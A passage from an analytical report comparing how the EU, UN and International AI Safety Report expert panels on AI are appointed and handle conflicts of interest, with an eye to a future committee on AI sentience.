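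A member who wanted to ask that question might argue that testing for signs of sentience is part of evaluating a model's capabilities. In November the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, so a member could propose it. The AI Office would then discuss the suggestion with them, and it might well prefer that the panel work on cyberattacks and loss of control. The panel's rules don't entitle members to AI Office funding for the topics they choose. Thomas Metzinger had trouble getting artificial suffering taken seriously on the Commission's earlier expert group.

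Even if the AI Office agreed, the panel might not have the right expertise. Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from cybersecurity to measuring the computing power used in training. None mentions consciousness, sentience or animal welfare. A neuroscientist who specialized in consciousness would have had to qualify in another area, such as the evaluation of AI models, and the Commission had no reason to prefer her to an applicant who knew nothing about consciousness.

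## The UN's AI scientific panel: members appointed by governments together

Unlike the EU's panel, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes people who work for Google, Meta and Microsoft. The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, appointed all 40 members at once in February 2026. The panel writes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field, but it doesn't make policy.

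### From the open call to a list of 40

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Under its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people on the basis of expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to government nominees. UN employees can't serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The affiliation limit would still allow 20 companies to fill the panel with two employees each.

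The call was open for about five weeks in the autumn of 2025. Applicants sent a form and a short CV for the unpaid positions, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. The UN's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

Guterres submitted his list in early February, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the debate. The United States asked for the vote and voted against the list. It called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" but did not object to any particular member. Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained, but the summary doesn't give their reasons.

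Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said he had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The description fits Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't reject Neznamov without rejecting the other 39. By contrast, the German Bundestag could turn down the AfD's nominee for the ethics council and still appoint everyone else. Voting on the whole list makes it harder for a majority to reject one scientist, whether because it dislikes their views or because they have a serious conflict of interest.

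### Who the members work for

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a biography of a few lines. The table counts each member once, using only those biographies. The first row covers members who currently work at a large company that develops AI. The second covers other members who founded or run a technology firm, including any who are also professors.

| Group | Members | Who they are |
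|---|---|---|
| Employees of large companies that develop AI | 5 | Staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank |
| Founders or heads of other technology firms | 6 | Tuka Alhanai, Awa Bousso Dramé, Vukosi Marivate, Román Orús, Piotr Sankowski, Jian Wang |
| Universities and public research bodies | 26 | Includes both co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Non-profit organisations | 1 | Bilal Mateen of the health organisation PATH |
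| No current employer given | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song |

Eleven of the 40 members work for, run or founded a technology company. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, which matches the first row if Sberbank is left out.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory, and his biography doesn't mention whether he still owns Alibaba shares. Leslie Teo is in the third row because he works for AI Singapore, a national programme, but he leads development of a large language model there. On a sentience committee, he would be judging his own product even though no company employs him.

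The count also leaves out grants, consulting fees and shareholdings, which the biographies rarely mention. One refers to its subject's "entrepreneurial impact" without naming a company. The 26 members in the third row therefore have no obvious company tie, but some may have ties that their biographies omit.

### How the panel handles conflicts

The founding resolution relies on disclosure, requiring candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality and members to keep their declarations up to date. During the negotiations, one draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure, though it covered potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. The next draft made disclosure compulsory.

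The resolution has no rules on recusal or on removing members, and it doesn't bar anyone because of their employer. But members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status that requires them to promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. A member who works for Meta could keep that promise and still worry about how her manager would react to the panel's report.

The resolution also didn't set the panel's procedures. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. All the member states of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, decide its conflict of interest policy, but the AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves. The British representative urged the new members to publish their procedures.

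The panel's first report did not settle the matter. In July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared the panel with three other bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database.
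- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

They want the AI panel to publish full declarations of interest and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. They stress that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum, as the article discloses, served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so she isn't a natural opponent of the panel.

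The report's sources show why recusal could matter. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a company post about GigaChat (a language model from Sberbank's group), an article on how well a GigaChat-based health assistant did in tests, and a blog post by Google's chief executive. These may be good sources for the points they support, but without published declarations and recusals, readers can't tell whether Neznamov or the panel's Google employee worked on those passages.

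In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

### Oxford's plan for a separate core committee

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stricter design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A small core committee would write the annual report. It would exclude current employees of companies or governments, and consultants who earned significant sums from either, but former employees could join.

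| Subject | Oxford proposal | What the UN adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Main body | 15 to 20 experts | 40 experts |
| Who approves the members | A council of 40 elected member states | The whole General Assembly |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years |
| Company employees | Barred from the core committee; at most three people with ties to industry or civil society in each of four working groups | Allowed if they disclose their interests |
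| Industry's advice | A separate council that meets at least three times a year | Informal consultation |
| Governments' power over the text | Amendments by a two-thirds majority; dissenting footnotes from any council member | None |

The ban would have kept the panel's five company employees off the core committee, along with Orús and Dramé while they worked for their own firms. But the working groups would have had 12 places for people with outside ties, enough for all 11 people in the first two rows of the earlier table if civil society took no more than one. The committee could therefore have used their knowledge without letting them write the main report.

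The industry council would have seen drafts of that report and could have added a footnote if all its members agreed. Rival developers could easily agree on a footnote disputing a finding about chatbots in general.

The ban on government employees is harder to apply. The proposal doesn't explain how to treat professors at state universities, who are public employees in many countries. Excluding them would remove a large share of the world's academics. Qinghua Lu, who works for Australia's national research agency, would probably have been ineligible even under a narrow reading of the ban.

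Morse and colleagues kept governments out of the core committee but gave them power over its conclusions, arguing that reports with government support would have more influence on policy. If all 40 states on the council voted, 27 could change the report's wording against the experts' wishes. By contrast, the UN states in its FAQ that its panel's findings don't need UN approval. According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this.

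The best arrangement for AI sentience might combine Oxford's committee, which would keep developers' employees away from the final judgement, with the UN's rule, which would stop governments from rewriting it. Many countries could lose investment because of an inconvenient finding about sentience, so a two-thirds majority against such a finding is plausible.

### The International AI Safety Report

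The International AI Safety Report gives governments a different role. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it after hosting an AI summit in 2023, and he published the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN can each nominate someone to a panel. The panel advises Bengio on the report's content, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

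More than half of the nominees on the July 2025 list worked for governments or international organisations. Each nominee owes their place to one government or organisation, the kind of dependence that a joint appointment is supposed to avoid. That dependence matters less here because the nominees only give advice. The UK alone chose the chair, and that choice was probably more important than any of the nominations.

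Under its written procedures, described in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should also acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and it can note dissenting views if attempts at consensus fail. The UN panel's first report instead represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complained that this obscured the disagreements the panel was supposed to document. On a sentience committee, a right to record dissent would make a biased appointment less damaging, because a conflicted member could dispute a finding but not remove it.

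The two projects share several people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Balaraman Ravindran is India's nominee to the advisory panel and a member of the UN panel. Amandeep Gill represents the UN on the advisory panel and coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. If bodies that cover all of AI overlap this much, international committees on AI sentience would probably overlap more.

### Whether many governments are safer than one

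Joint appointment did protect the panel from the United States. The US, the most powerful country in AI, opposed the panel but couldn't block it, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Inquirer. Two of the panel's members are American. No government can dismiss the members in a day, the way Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee.

But much of the power to choose members moved to the Secretary-General's office. The Assembly saw one name for each seat, and people outside the UN could not easily compare the list with the roughly 2,560 rejected applicants. UN staff also helped narrow the field. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres credits two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office with reviewing the candidates. That office, which Gill heads, now coordinates the panel's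 secretariat, although Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to it. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, which limits the office's influence over the text.

Members can still depend on their own governments, whoever appointed them to the panel. Neznamov chairs a national commission in Russia, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee under Japan's Cabinet Office. Either could lose that post if he displeased officials at home, and the General Assembly could do nothing about it.

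A few governments can also gain influence through funding. The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own and required the UN to support it from existing resources. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have contributed. The resolution requires contributions to be public, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions in the panel's report. They suggest pooling the money so that no government's support pays for a particular piece of work.

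The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. Closing the panel then would take a majority of governments, so one hostile government couldn't do it alone.

### What it costs in speed and expertise

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the panel, and it first met on 3 March 2026, more than 17 months later. Its members then wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and over 60 times online. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary. Appointing the members jointly was slow, but leaving governments out of the writing saved far more time. The short schedule also gave outside scientists less time to check the text.

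The effect on expertise is harder to judge. Each country can have only two members, even though companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the panel's own report. The limit is looser than it looks because, like the EU's quotas, it does not depend on where people work. At least eight members have posts at American universities, including scientists from Senegal, Latvia, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The UN also had 65 applicants for every seat, so it could balance countries and still choose well-qualified people.

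An AI sentience committee would have fewer candidates than the UN panel, and the affiliation limit might hurt it more than the nationality limit. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* has ten authors, four of whom gave New York University as their affiliation, so at least two of those four would have to be left out. Leaving members unpaid would narrow the field further, because a tenured professor or a developer's employee can give up weeks of her time more easily than a researcher at a small non-profit.

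The UN panel can write thematic briefs on subjects it considers necessary, so it could take up AI sentience without asking any government. But none of its 40 members' biographies mentions work on consciousness or sentience. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who specialises in AI ethics, probably comes closest. For a brief on sentience, the panel would have to rely heavily on outside experts. The resolution's disclosure rules apply only to candidates and members, so they would not cover those experts.
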